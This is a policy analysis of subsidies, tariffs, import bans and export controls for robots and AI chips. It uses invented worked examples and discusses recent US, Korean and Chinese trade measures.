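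None of these studies covers robots, and the result depends heavily on the learning rate. Suppose the entrant's robots cost $48,800 and the leader's $20,000, as before, but costs fall only 9.2% per doubling. After another 150,000 robots, each one would still cost the entrant $33,200. The subsidy would have cost $2.6 billion by then, even if the leader's cost had stayed at $20,000. The rest of the gap would be due to something other than experience, such as cheaper suppliers or a better design, and paying for volume would not remove it.

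Governments can easily overestimate how quickly costs fall with experience. For years, the standard estimate for chips was a 28% drop with each doubling of cumulative output. Irwin and Klenow traced this figure to a simple comparison of average prices and total output from 1964 to 1975, which attributed the entire fall in prices to experience even though other factors contributed. Higher output also doesn't lower costs automatically. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that chip factories cut their costs through deliberate work on faults and yields. A subsidy for each robot produced rewards output whether or not the manufacturer does that work.

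### Winning profits from foreign rivals

Some industries have room for very few firms in the whole world, and those firms can earn far more than a normal return. In papers from 1983 and 1985, the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed that a government could sometimes capture such profits for its own country. Krugman (1987), in *Is Free Trade Passé?*, explains the idea with an invented example. Boeing and Airbus can each build a new aircraft, which they would sell only in other countries. The market is big enough for one of them. Each cell shows Boeing's profit, then Airbus's:

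| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing builds** | −5, −5 | 100, 0 |
| **Boeing stays out** | 0, 100 | 0, 0 |

Boeing has a head start and commits first. Airbus would lose 5 by building too, so it stays out and Boeing earns 100. Suppose that, before Boeing commits, Europe promises to pay Airbus 10 if it builds the aircraft, whatever Boeing does. Airbus will earn 5 if both build and 110 if it builds alone, so it will build either way. Boeing can see this and stays out. Europe spends 10 and Airbus earns 110, which leaves Europe 100 better off at America's expense.

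The subsidy works only if America does not respond. If America promises Boeing 10 as well, both firms build and each makes a profit of 5, but each country's taxpayers have paid 10. Each country is then 5 worse off than if it had stayed out. America would lose less by giving way, so it would match the subsidy only in the hope that Europe backs down first. Governments may well take that risk for an industry they consider vital.

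The profit of 100 also depends on limited competition. If other firms can enter the market, they will do so until the unusual profits are gone, and the subsidy will go to customers abroad through lower prices. The market for humanoids looks more like this than like the market for large aircraft, since many Chinese makers are cutting prices and losing money. Strain-wave gears are closer to the model, but Leaderdrive's rapid growth shows that a newcomer can still take business from the leader. AI accelerators fit best because they have few suppliers and high profits, but US companies already lead that market.

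A subsidy can also benefit foreign parts suppliers, a problem Ishikawa and Spencer (1999) raise for export subsidies of this kind. A manufacturer that sells more will buy more components, often from abroad. If a US humanoid maker buys its actuators from China, a subsidy for its robots increases Chinese suppliers' sales and may let them raise their prices.

Krugman's example keeps the arithmetic simple by leaving out domestic customers. But American factories buy robots, and a single domestic winner could charge them high prices. A subsidy may also hurt other exporters. Cafe Hayek (2019), an economics blog, quotes a later passage in which Krugman points out that a subsidized industry bids up the price of domestic resources that other industries need. If robot makers hire engineers away from an aerospace company, the country may gain profits in one market and lose them in another. A government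 would have to know a great deal about both industries to be sure of a net gain.

### What the whole economy could gain

Even well-chosen subsidies may not make a country much richer. *The Textbook Case for Industrial Policy* (Bartelme, Costinot and colleagues, 2024) uses trade data from 61 countries to estimate how much an industry's productivity rises as it grows. It examines whether countries with high domestic demand for a product also export more of it, which would suggest that a larger industry has lower costs. The estimates imply that doubling the workforce in the average manufacturing sector raises productivity by about 16%.

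That effect is large, but the gain from exploiting it is small. A government that subsidized each sector by exactly the right amount would raise GDP by an average of 1.08%, or 4.06% if the model includes the industries that buy cheaper inputs from the subsidized ones. Both figures are permanent increases in the level of GDP, not in its yearly growth rate. MIT's *Miracle, or marginal gain?* (2024) contrasts them with South Korea, where GDP per person grew by 6.82% a year from 1960 to 1989.

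For one industry, Bartelme and colleagues' approximation works out as follows:

yearly gain = ½ × scale elasticity × growth of the industry × its value added

The scale elasticity measures how strongly an industry's productivity responds to its size, and it averages 0.21. If a hypothetical robot industry adds $10 billion of value a year and the best possible subsidy expands it by half, the gain is ½ × 0.21 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or about $525 million a year. The gain is much smaller than the $5 billion of new production because most of that production comes from workers and equipment that would have produced something else. The ½ is there because each further expansion draws in costlier resources, until the last one brings no net benefit.

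Demand is the main limit on the gain. If all workers could move into the sector with the strongest scale effects, the average gain would be 12.4%, but customers don't want that much more of its products. Robots may be an exception, because a fall in price might increase their sales far more than it would for most manufactured goods. A humanoid that costs $20,000 could do jobs for which nobody would consider one at $130,000. The study divides manufacturing into only 15 sectors, too few to show whether robots are an exception. It also leaves out strategic goals, as MIT notes.

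Bartelme and colleagues assume that the government also sets the best possible taxes on trade. Without those taxes, a subsidy can leave the country worse off. When a country subsidizes an industry, it exports more of that industry's products and pushes down their price abroad. Its terms of trade worsen, meaning it has to export more to pay for the same imports. Lashkaripour and Lugovskyy (2023), in *Profits, Scale Economies, and the Gains from Trade and Industrial Policy*, calculated this effect for 43 economies and found that the average country would lose 2.7% of its GDP if it alone subsidized industries according to their economies of scale. If all countries did so together, the average gain would be 3.2%. Even ideal import tariffs, used alone, would add only 0.6%.

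The 2.7% is a reason for caution about broad programmes, but it is weak evidence about a US robot subsidy. The United States imports far more industrial robots than it exports, so extra production would mostly replace imports at first. The problem would grow if the industry became a large exporter. Agreeing on subsidies with Japan, Germany and South Korea would reduce the problem and make allies less likely to use subsidies to take customers from one another.

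### Security as insurance

A country may want domestic plants even if they never become competitive, in case the rival stops selling. Juhász and colleagues point out that buyers ignore this risk. This matters especially where experience lowers costs, because the leading firm becomes cheaper, wins more orders and gains still more experience, until everyone depends on a few plants. Goldberg and colleagues argue that this could justify a subsidy even if firms keep everything they learn to themselves.

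Such a subsidy is a form of insurance, and the most that it is worth paying each year is roughly

premium = p × s × L

where p is the chance of a cut-off in any year, L is the loss it would cause and s is the share of that loss the measure would prevent. L should leave out any losses that companies would prevent on their own. A government might reasonably pay somewhat more than this to avoid a catastrophe, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

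In the gearbox example, where imports cost $1,000 each, essential plants need 20,000 units a year. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a cut-off begins, and that going without those gearboxes would cost the country $1 billion a year. Full protection for the first year is then worth 0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million annually. The government has several ways to buy it (again, the figures are invented):

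| Measure | Extra cost per year | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile of 20,000 gearboxes, with holding costs of 8% of their value | $1.6 million | One year |
| Contract with an allied supplier at $1,100 each | $2 million | As long as the ally can deliver |
| Subsidy for domestic production of 20,000 a year | $8 million | As long as the plants have materials |

Domestic production is better compared with the stockpile than considered alone. All of the options cost less than $20 million, so a government that considered only domestic production would conclude that it was worth the money. If a quarter of cut-offs last two years and the rest last one, domestic plants would also cover the second year, which is worth another 0.02 × 0.25 × $1 billion = $5 million a year. But they cost $6.4 million more than the stockpile, while a second year's supply of gearboxes would cost only $1.6 million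 more. In this example, a stockpile is cheaper than domestic production until it has to last five years.

The usefulness of a stockpile depends on the product. Magnets are good candidates because they keep for years and take up little space. They also need a stockpile more than most parts do, because no ally can yet supply them on anything like China's scale. AI accelerators are poor candidates because newer chips quickly make them outdated. Robots already in factories would keep working if imports stopped, so a cut-off would at first prevent only expansion and some repairs, and a stock of spare parts would allow many of those repairs. The loss would be much larger in a war, when arms makers might need to expand quickly.

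The United States buys most of its imported factory robot arms from allies and very few from China, so insurance against China is a weak argument for subsidizing whole robot arms. Allies are less reliable suppliers in a crisis that also affects them. A war in East Asia, for example, could close shipping routes from Japan and South Korea, and both countries might keep their robots for their own factories.

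Domestic capacity may also make a cut-off less likely, since a rival gains little by withholding something the country can make for itself, though this advantage is hard to price. A large stockpile has some of the same effect, but the rival can wait for it to run out. Neither benefit is worth much if the domestic plant depends on the same rival for another part. For a motor factory that uses Chinese magnets, s is close to zero until the government has also secured a supply of magnets.

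## Comparing a subsidy with a tariff or import ban on robots

A government can support domestic robot production with a subsidy funded by taxpayers or with a tariff, which makes the factories that buy robots pay more because domestic makers can raise their prices once imports cost more. Both policies can give the makers the same help, but a tariff also discourages factories from buying robots.

### The same output from a subsidy and a tariff

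Suppose a country can import any number of robots at a world price of $40,000 (all figures in this example are invented). At a price of P dollars, its factories buy 60,000 − 0.5P robots a year and its own makers produce 0.4(P − 30,000). At the world price, factories buy 40,000 robots, 4,000 of them from domestic makers.

The government wants to double domestic output to 8,000 robots. Makers will produce that many only if they receive $50,000 per robot, $10,000 above the world price.

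A subsidy of $10,000 per robot gives domestic makers the difference directly and costs the treasury $80 million a year. Factories still pay $40,000 and install as many robots as before. Of the $80 million, $60 million becomes extra profit for the makers. The other $20 million is deadweight loss, meaning value lost to everyone, because the 4,000 additional robots cost an average of $45,000 each to make at home and the country could have imported them for $40,000.

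A tariff of $10,000, or 25%, raises the price of an imported robot from $40,000 to $50,000. Domestic makers can then charge $50,000 too, so they produce 8,000 robots, as they do under the subsidy. But factories now pay the higher price for every robot, and they install 5,000 fewer. Those 5,000 would have been worth an average of $45,000 each to their buyers, $5,000 more than the import price without the tariff, so the tariff wastes another $25 million.

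| | No policy | $10,000 subsidy | $10,000 tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price factories pay | $40,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Robots made at home | 4,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Robots imported | 36,000 | 32,000 | 27,000 |
| Robots installed | 40,000 | 40,000 | 35,000 |
| Effect on the treasury | 0 | −$80 million | +$270 million |
| Effect on factories that buy robots | 0 | 0 | −$375 million |
| Effect on domestic makers | 0 | +$60 million | +$60 million |
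| Deadweight loss | 0 | $20 million | $45 million |

The tariff is equivalent to the subsidy plus a $10,000 tax on every robot anyone buys. That tax would raise $350 million, which would pay for the subsidy and leave the treasury with the same $270 million it would collect from the tariff. The tax does not increase domestic output. Any learning or security benefits from making 8,000 robots at home are the same under either policy, so they cannot justify choosing the tariff.

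### The case for the tariff's revenue

So far the example assumes that the government can raise $80 million without doing any damage. In reality, taxes discourage people from working, saving or spending. Suppose each dollar of ordinary tax revenue wastes w dollars in this way. In millions of dollars, the full costs are then:

subsidy: 20 + 80w

tariff: 45 − 270w

An advantage of the tariff is that the government can use its revenue to cut other taxes. The two costs are equal when w, the waste per dollar raised by ordinary taxes, is 25/350, or about 7 cents. If w is higher, the tariff is cheaper.

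They may well do so. In 1992 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to assume a waste of 25 cents per dollar. At that rate, the subsidy costs the country $40 million a year, while the tariff leaves it $22.5 million better off.

Foreign makers may also pay part of the tariff by cutting their prices. Suppose they lower the price by $1,000 when they lose 9,000 sales, and the government sets the tariff at $11,000 so that factories still pay $50,000. The treasury collects another $27 million from the foreign makers, and the country's loss falls from $45 million to $18 million. A subsidy also takes sales from foreign makers, but fewer, and if they cut prices in proportion to the sales they lose, the subsidy's cost to the country falls from $20 million to about $6.5 million. The subsidy still wastes less than the tariff, but the break-even point drops from 7 cents to 3 cents.

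### The case against taxing a capital good

The 7 cents is the average waste from the tax on buyers, $25 million divided by $350 million. The revenue argument is therefore a claim that robots are better to tax than whatever the government taxes now. If that were true, the government should also tax domestically made robots, even if it did not care whether robots were made at home.

Economists have a general reason to doubt that a tariff on robots is good policy. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production* (1971) that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people consume and not what firms use in production. A sales tax on cars raises money without changing how carmakers build them. A tax on robots makes cars more expensive and pushes carmakers towards a costlier way of building them. Foreign carmakers don't pay the tax, so domestic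 carmakers also lose sales.

Those conditions include a free choice of other taxes, which no real government has. Without that choice, a small tax on robots might be worthwhile, for instance because robots lower some workers' wages and the government cannot compensate those workers directly. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimate in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* that the tax should be between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, far below the 25% in the example.

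The supply and demand figures include only what a robot is worth to the factory that installs it, but a robot may also benefit other people. If ordinary taxes waste 25 cents per dollar, the tariff is ahead of the subsidy by $62.5 million. The tariff prevents 5,000 installations, so benefits to others of $12,500 per robot would cancel that advantage. If taxes waste only 10 cents per dollar, benefits of $2,000 per robot would be enough to cancel it.

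Nobody has a reliable figure for these outside benefits. In *Equipment Investment and Economic Growth* (1991), Bradford De Long and Lawrence Summers compared countries and found that investing another 1% of GDP in equipment was associated with about a third of a percentage point more growth a year, more than the buyers' own returns would explain. But Alan Auerbach, Kevin Hassett and Stephen Oliner reanalysed the data in 1994 and found that ordinary returns could account for the pattern in rich countries.

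For robots, the effect on people other than the makers and buyers could even be harmful. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared US local labour markets and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. This supports a tax on robots, but not a subsidy for making them unless the country would install just as many without it.

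The answer also depends on how strongly buyers react to the price. If the tariff stopped 10,000 installations instead of 5,000, the break-even point would rise from 7 cents to about 17. Buyers of humanoids are probably very sensitive to price, since most humanoids still cost more than a factory can recover in two years. A 25% tariff could eliminate a large pool of potential customers. Car plants that have to replace worn-out welding arms have less choice about buying.

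The revenue argument is therefore sound in principle but a weak reason for a 25% tariff on robots, because a government could pay for the subsidy in the example with a tiny increase in a broad consumption tax. The case for the tariff would be stronger if robot purchases responded little to price and extra robots brought few benefits to anyone but their buyers.

### What a ban changes

An import ban raises no revenue and removes the limit that imports place on the domestic price. With the $10,000 tariff, a domestic maker can't charge more than $50,000, because its customers would import instead.

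In the example, a ban raises the price to $80,000, where domestic supply equals demand. Factories install 20,000 robots, half as many as before, and lose $1.2 billion a year. Domestic makers gain $480 million, and the remaining $720 million is deadweight loss. Domestic output is also higher, at 20,000 robots. A subsidy could achieve the same output with $800 million of public money and a deadweight loss of $320 million, and factories would still install 40,000 robots.

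Even this assumes that the makers can expand fivefold and that they compete. If they could make only 4,000 robots in the first year, the price would rise to $112,000. A maker with no rivals would limit output to about 13,800 robots and charge about $92,000.

A quota of 27,000 imported robots would produce the same $50,000 price as the tariff, as long as domestic makers competed. But the $270 million would go to whoever held the import licences, often the foreign makers, unless the government auctioned the licences.

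### Who paid for recent US tariffs

In 2018 the United States put new tariffs of 10 to 50% on about $283 billion of imports. *The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare* (Amiti, Redding and Weinstein, 2019) compared price changes for imports that faced new tariffs with those for imports that did not, using narrowly defined products from each country. Foreign sellers barely lowered their prices, so US buyers paid almost the full cost of the tariffs. By December 2018 they were paying $3.2 billion a month in extra duties, and the deadweight loss was another $1.4 billion a month.

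That is 44 cents of waste per dollar of revenue, compared with 17 cents for the tariff in the example. One likely reason is that many of the 2018 tariffs applied only to China. An importer who switches to a supplier in Vietnam pays a higher price, but the treasury collects no tariff. A tariff on Chinese robots alone would have the same weakness.

Foreign sellers sometimes absorb more of a tariff. In a follow-up a year later, Amiti and colleagues found that steel exporters had cut their prices enough to cover about half of the tariff. Robots vary more between makers than steel does, and a factory that has programmed its lines around one brand cannot easily switch, so robot makers probably have less reason than steel exporters to cut prices.

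Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce, economists at the Federal Reserve, studied the effect on jobs in *Disentangling the Effects of the 2018–2019 Tariffs on a Globally Connected U.S. Manufacturing Sector* (2019). For each manufacturing industry they measured how much of its home market the tariffs protected, how much they raised the cost of its inputs, and how much of its exports faced retaliation. They then compared industries with high exposure (the 75th percentile) and low exposure (the 25th):

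| Effect of higher exposure | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| Protection from imports | +0.3% |
| More expensive inputs | −1.1% |
| Retaliation against exports | −0.7% |

Higher input costs also raised manufacturers' prices by 4.1%. These are differences between industries, so they don't show how many jobs the whole country lost. The data also end too early to include many new factories, the main benefit tariff supporters hope for. A robot tariff would harm other manufacturers in much the same way as the input tariffs did, but more slowly, because factories buy robots every few years rather than every month.

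By the end of 2018, trading partners had retaliated against US tariffs with duties averaging 16% on about $121 billion of US exports. Pablo Fajgelbaum and colleagues estimated in *The Return to Protectionism* (2020) that this reduced US exports of the targeted products by 9.9%. A subsidy can also provoke a response, since trade rules allow duties on subsidized exports, but other countries have few such exports to tax if the subsidized production mainly replaces imports.

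The pattern in 2025 was similar, although the tariffs were much broader. Amiti, Flanagan and colleagues found in *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, that US importers bore 94% of the cost from January to August and 86% in November. The foreign share therefore rose to 14%, which is enough to matter for the comparison with a subsidy. These figures don't show how much of their cost importers passed on to customers.

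*The Incidence of Tariffs*, by Gita Gopinath and Brent Neiman, found that the duties importers actually paid in 2025 were about half as high as the announced rates implied, partly because of exemptions and goods already at sea.

The government sees the results more favourably. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Updates Tariffs on Steel, Aluminum, and Copper Imports*, a June 2026 fact sheet, credits tariffs with new steel plants and reports that manufacturing had expanded for five months in a row by May. The claim about steel plants is plausible, since a steel tariff should lead to more of them. The manufacturing expansion is weak evidence either way, because so much else was happening, including a boom in data-centre construction.

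### US tariffs on robots and machinery

The United States still has no tariff specifically on robots, and officials have until 26 April 2027 to report on the talks that the October proclamation ordered. The underlying investigation, which began in September 2025, also covers computer-controlled machining centres, grinding machines, presses, industrial furnaces and laser cutters, among others, according to 凤凰网's *特朗普认定进口威胁国家安全，却暂缓加税，为制造业成本留出缓冲* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. A new robot or gearbox factory would need many of these machines.

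President Trump chose to seek talks on imported robots rather than impose immediate tariffs. According to 商傳媒's *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026), a Taiwanese report, this was his third such decision in about three months, after wind turbines and commercial aircraft. The report quotes Robert Little, a former head of robotics strategy at the components company Novanta, who worries most about the domestic supply of sensors, actuators and precision gears.

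A tariff on those parts would undo some of the protection for robot makers. If a domestic maker in the example uses $20,000 of imported parts per robot, a 25% tariff on parts adds $5,000 to its costs, which offsets half of the $10,000 price increase. If every domestic maker were in this position, their output would rise to 6,000 robots instead of 8,000.

Imported robots may still face general tariffs. In July 2026 the United States announced duties of 10 to 12.5% on goods from 60 trading partners, including Japan and South Korea, over forced labour concerns (The Korea Times, *US announces 12.5% tariffs on Korea, Japan over forced labor concerns*, 2026). On 25 November it proposed further duties on goods from 14 partners over industrial overcapacity. South Korea would keep its 15% tariff ceiling under this proposal (Jie, *Korea to retain 15% tariff cap under new US tariff proposal*, 2026).

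For some machinery the United States has recently lowered its tariffs. In April 2026 it set duties of 50% on steel, aluminium and copper products and 25% on many goods made largely from those metals. The White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* recalls that fixed industrial machinery and power equipment got a temporary rate of 15%. The June proclamation extended similar treatment to other equipment:

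- Farm machinery such as combine harvesters went from 25% to 15%.
- Mobile industrial equipment such as bulldozers and forklifts also went to 15%, but only if it comes from partners with a trade deal. These include Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the European Union.
- Equipment qualifies for 10% if at least 85% of its steel, aluminium and copper, by weight, comes from the United States. The threshold used to be 95%.

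The 15% and 10% rates are ceilings that include the ordinary import duty, according to *Annexed Opportunity*, a law firm's guide (Tabor, O'Casey and colleagues, 2026). The cuts took effect on 8 June, and most last until the end of 2027. They apply only to products whose customs codes are on the official lists, so an importer of robots has to check each model's code.

The White House said it made the cuts temporary to encourage near-term investment. That reasoning is close to the economists' argument against taxing capital goods. In the example, lowering the tariff from 25% to 15% reduces the deadweight loss from $45 million to about $16 million, while domestic output falls only from 8,000 robots to 6,400. Researchers could also use the cuts to help settle how price-sensitive buyers are, by comparing purchases of equipment whose duty fell with purchases of similar equipment whose duty stayed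 at 25%, though some buyers will have ordered early to beat the 2027 deadline.

### South Korea's case against foreign robot arms

South Korea has gone further than the United States on ordinary factory robot arms. After a complaint by HD Hyundai Robotics, the Korea Trade Commission investigated arms with four or more axes from Japan and China. In September 2025 it made a preliminary finding of dumping (selling abroad for less than at home or below cost). It recommended provisional duties of 21.17% to 43.60%, depending on the maker, which would apply only while the investigation continued.

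In an anti-dumping case, officials check whether the dumping has harmed domestic makers, but world trade rules don't require them to weigh that harm against what a duty would cost buyers. This matters a great deal in South Korea, whose factories rely heavily on robots. A duty near the top of that range would raise the price of a $40,000 arm by about $17,000 if the foreign maker absorbed none of it.

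The complaint is still stronger than a general demand for protection. If a foreign maker sells below cost only until its Korean competitors close, Korean factories could later pay more than they saved. But to charge those higher prices, the maker would have to keep new competitors out, which seems difficult when Japanese, European and Chinese companies are all competing for the same customers.

### The US ban on new foreign-made mobile robots

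On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new models of foreign-made "advanced robotic devices". Most electronic products need FCC approval before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. FCC (2026) adds the robots to the agency's Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Drones and home internet routers were already on the list.

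The US ban on robot imports applies to every foreign country and to almost any robot that moves along the ground at a distance from its operator, although CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026) describes it as a ban on humanoids and four-legged robots aimed at China. To be covered, a robot must also weigh more than 4.4 pounds including its dock, sense its surroundings, run control software and have a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, according to Tom's Hardware. Many robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers meet these conditions. The law firm Crowell says automated vehicles that follow fixed paths through a warehouse may meet them too.

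The rule does not apply to fixed factory arms, which make up most of the robots that US factories buy. A fact sheet from the FCC (2026) also confirms that companies can keep importing and selling models that already had approval, and that federal agencies can still buy and use new ones. For now, the older models limit what domestic makers can charge, but this limit will weaken as those models become outdated.

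#### A rule about parts as well as robots

A robot assembled in the United States also counts as foreign if domestic components make up 65% or less of the cost of all its components, according to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The threshold rises to 75% in 2029, and parts from allies do not count toward it.

This is a demanding test for humanoids. Actuators account for at least 40% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, so an American company that imports all of them, whether from China or Japan, will fail the test even if it makes everything else at home. Individual parts are not on the list, so anyone can still import a gearbox or a motor.

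Nam (2026), in *US scrutiny of foreign robots, parts likely to benefit Korean makers*, expects suppliers such as LG Innotek and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to gain as robot makers look for alternatives to Chinese parts. They might gain, but only within the 35% that can come from abroad. South Korea's robot makers, however, are already losing sales. Moon (2026) reports in *Samsung's Rainbow Robotics isn’t rattled by US robot curbs* that Samsung's subsidiary Rainbow Robotics has stopped shipping its RB-Y1 humanoid to the United States.

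#### Exemptions

Foreign makers have until 1 January 2028 to apply to the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, for an exemption. They must submit a plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment. A company officer must certify the application, and the company then reports its progress quarterly. The department can end the exemption and bar the company from applying again. Sidley reasonably treats this as industrial policy, since the government is using access to the US market to obtain investment that it might otherwise have had to subsidize.

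The FCC granted the first exemption for robots in September 2026, to four product lines from the Swedish mower company Husqvarna (Davis, 2026, *FCC Grants First Robotics Ban Exemption to a Robomower Company*). Almost no robots on the market met the rule's requirements without an exemption.

Owners of older robots need permission for some changes too. Until at least 2029, the FCC allows software updates that protect users, but hardware changes need a separate waiver. *Covered List Roundup*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that the FCC granted the first such waiver in October 2026. Intel apparently received it, for foreign-made robots in its factories, based on TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. A large chipmaker can afford the lawyers, but for a small manufacturer with a few warehouse robots, the paperwork may cost more than the change.

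### The security case for a ban

The calculations so far leave out spying and sabotage. A mobile robot carries cameras through homes and factories, and whoever controls its software could copy what it records or make it move. The government's security finding cites both dangers and, as the law firm K&L Gates (2026) points out, refers to actual incidents. In one, a flaw discovered in early 2026 exposed camera feeds and floor plans from thousands of household robots.

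A subsidy leaves this risk in place, and a tariff only makes the risky robot more expensive. If the danger is serious enough, a ban can be right even though it is the most wasteful way to increase production. But the government should have to show that foreign production makes an attack more likely, that the ban would prevent a good part of the damage, and that no cheaper rule would do as well.

The incident with household robots does not establish the first of these, because carelessly written software can expose camera feeds wherever the robot comes from. The case is much stronger for China, where the government can require companies to cooperate with its intelligence services, than for Sweden or South Korea. A US rule on internet-connected cars makes this distinction by applying only to suppliers with links to China or Russia. Cleary Trade Watch (2026) describes a provision in the House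 of Representatives' defence bill that similarly targets humanoid robots from foreign adversaries.

The July ban also fits the risk poorly in some respects. A robot can pass the 65% test with a Chinese radio module and foreign software, because only the place of manufacture and the cost of parts matter. The Department of War considers where the software comes from only when a company applies for an exemption. Thousands of older Chinese robots can also keep entering the country. A sudden ban on existing models would have hurt their users, but allowing them in means the ban will reduce the risk slowly.

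More precise rules are possible. Since October 2026 the FCC has refused approval to certain devices that contain processing chips from companies on its list, wherever the device was made. It has taken two products off the market for this reason. The government could also require robots to work without a connection to the maker's servers, or have independent engineers inspect updates, but inspection is difficult because a deliberate flaw can look like an ordinary mistake.

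The government could instead keep foreign robots out of sensitive places only. In the example, domestic makers already produce 4,000 robots a year at the world price. If military suppliers, ports and power stations needed 2,000 of them, requiring those buyers to choose domestic robots would cost almost nothing, compared with $720 million a year for a complete ban. This would not protect against a rival that could disable thousands of ordinary warehouse robots at once. That danger depends mostly on who controls the robots' software updates, so a ban limited to makers under the rival's control would deal with it while leaving allied robots on the market.

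## Withholding chips and tools from a rival

An export control loses domestic companies some of their customers, so it makes sense only if it deprives the rival of something important for long enough to matter.

### How an export control works

The government first looks for a product that the rival needs, cannot make well and can buy from only a few companies. Chipmaking has several such products. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI accelerator, comes almost entirely from two South Korean companies and one American one. If a product has a dozen suppliers, or engineers can easily design around it, an export control mostly shifts the rival's purchases to other suppliers or products.

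For export controls to work, other countries that make the product have to restrict it too. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, describe how Chinese companies that could no longer buy US chip technology bought more lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. The Dutch government restricted those sales only several years later, under US pressure. According to CEPA's *Export Controls*, coordination is difficult partly because a US administration can impose controls quickly and alone, whereas in Europe both Brussels and national governments have a say. The United States also claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, but that works only while foreign companies need the technology.

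Export controls can fail even among close allies. During the Cold War, allies coordinated their controls through a committee called CoCom, but in the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on CoCom's lessons, describes controls on China as even more difficult. China is a far bigger customer than the Soviet Union ever was.

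Officials also have to stop workarounds. Sellers can design products that fall just below a rule's technical limit, smugglers can ship through a third country, and the rival can rent chips that stay abroad. The rival can also stock up before a rule takes effect. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI.

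If all of this works, the controlling country gains time while the rival develops a substitute. The time is wasted if the substitute arrives before the lead has brought any advantage.

### How long the rival goes without

Suppose a rival imports 100 units of a product each year and makes 20, and its own output grows 20% a year. An export control cuts its imports to 20. The rival's own manufacturers now have many more customers, so their output grows 50% a year instead (all figures are invented).

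| Year | Rival's supply without the control | Rival's supply with the control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 40 |
| 1 | 124 | 50 |
| 2 | 129 | 65 |
| 3 | 135 | 88 |
| 4 | 141 | 121 |
| 5 | 150 | 172 |
| 6 | 160 | 248 |
| 7 | 172 | 362 |

For about four years, the rival gets less each year than it would have without the control, and from year five it gets more. If the product lasts, as a machine tool does, the cumulative total matters more than the yearly supply. The rival's total is lower than it would have been without the control until year seven. After that its total is higher, and it also has a much larger industry of its own.

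Nearly everything depends on how much the control speeds up domestic production:

| Yearly growth of the rival's own output under the control | Supply in year 5 (150 without the control) | First year in which supply is higher than without the control |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52 | Never |
| 20% | 70 | Never |
| 30% | 94 | Year 9 |
| 40% | 128 | Year 6 |
| 50% | 172 | Year 5 |

Supporters and opponents of chip controls disagree mostly about which row of the table is right, but also about what would have happened without the controls. If the rival's government was going to subsidize its own makers until they grew 50% a year anyway, the control does not speed up their growth and only deprives the rival of 80 units every year.

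A government can withhold chipmaking machines as well as chips. A ban on chips gives the rival's chipmakers more customers, while a ban on the machines makes it harder for them to supply those customers. Some people who favour selling chips to China therefore still want to withhold the machines. They hope that Chinese buyers will stay with American chips and that Chinese chipmakers will grow slowly. But China would get the computing power now, when a lead in AI may matter most.

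### US chip controls since 2022

US policy has tightened overall, but with several reversals:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States requires licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips. |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of advanced chipmaking tools. |
| October 2023 | The United States extends its rule to chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits. |
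| December 2024 | It adds high-bandwidth memory and more tools. |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China. |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| July 2025 | It allows H20 sales again. China then restricts imports of the chip. |
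| January 2026 | It agrees to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case. |
| November 2026 | It requires licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies from abroad. |

The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious of these. It would have restricted advanced chips almost everywhere, but exempted data-centre operators that agreed to track and report where their chips were (Rhodium Group, *Silent Saboteurs*, 2025). Chip companies and US allies protested.

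As one condition of the H200 decision, exporters must certify that their sales to China will not reduce the supply for American customers. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that the rule gives no method for judging this. When customers are waiting for chips, almost any sale to China could delay someone else's order.

The November rule deals with renting chips remotely. A Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could usually still rent one in a country such as Malaysia and use it over the internet. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), describes the rule as aligning remote access with the limits on physical shipments.

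According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence under the rule if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million on a scale that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a leading accelerator when it came out in 2022, scores almost 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them. Data centres that work together as one count as one. Operators that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

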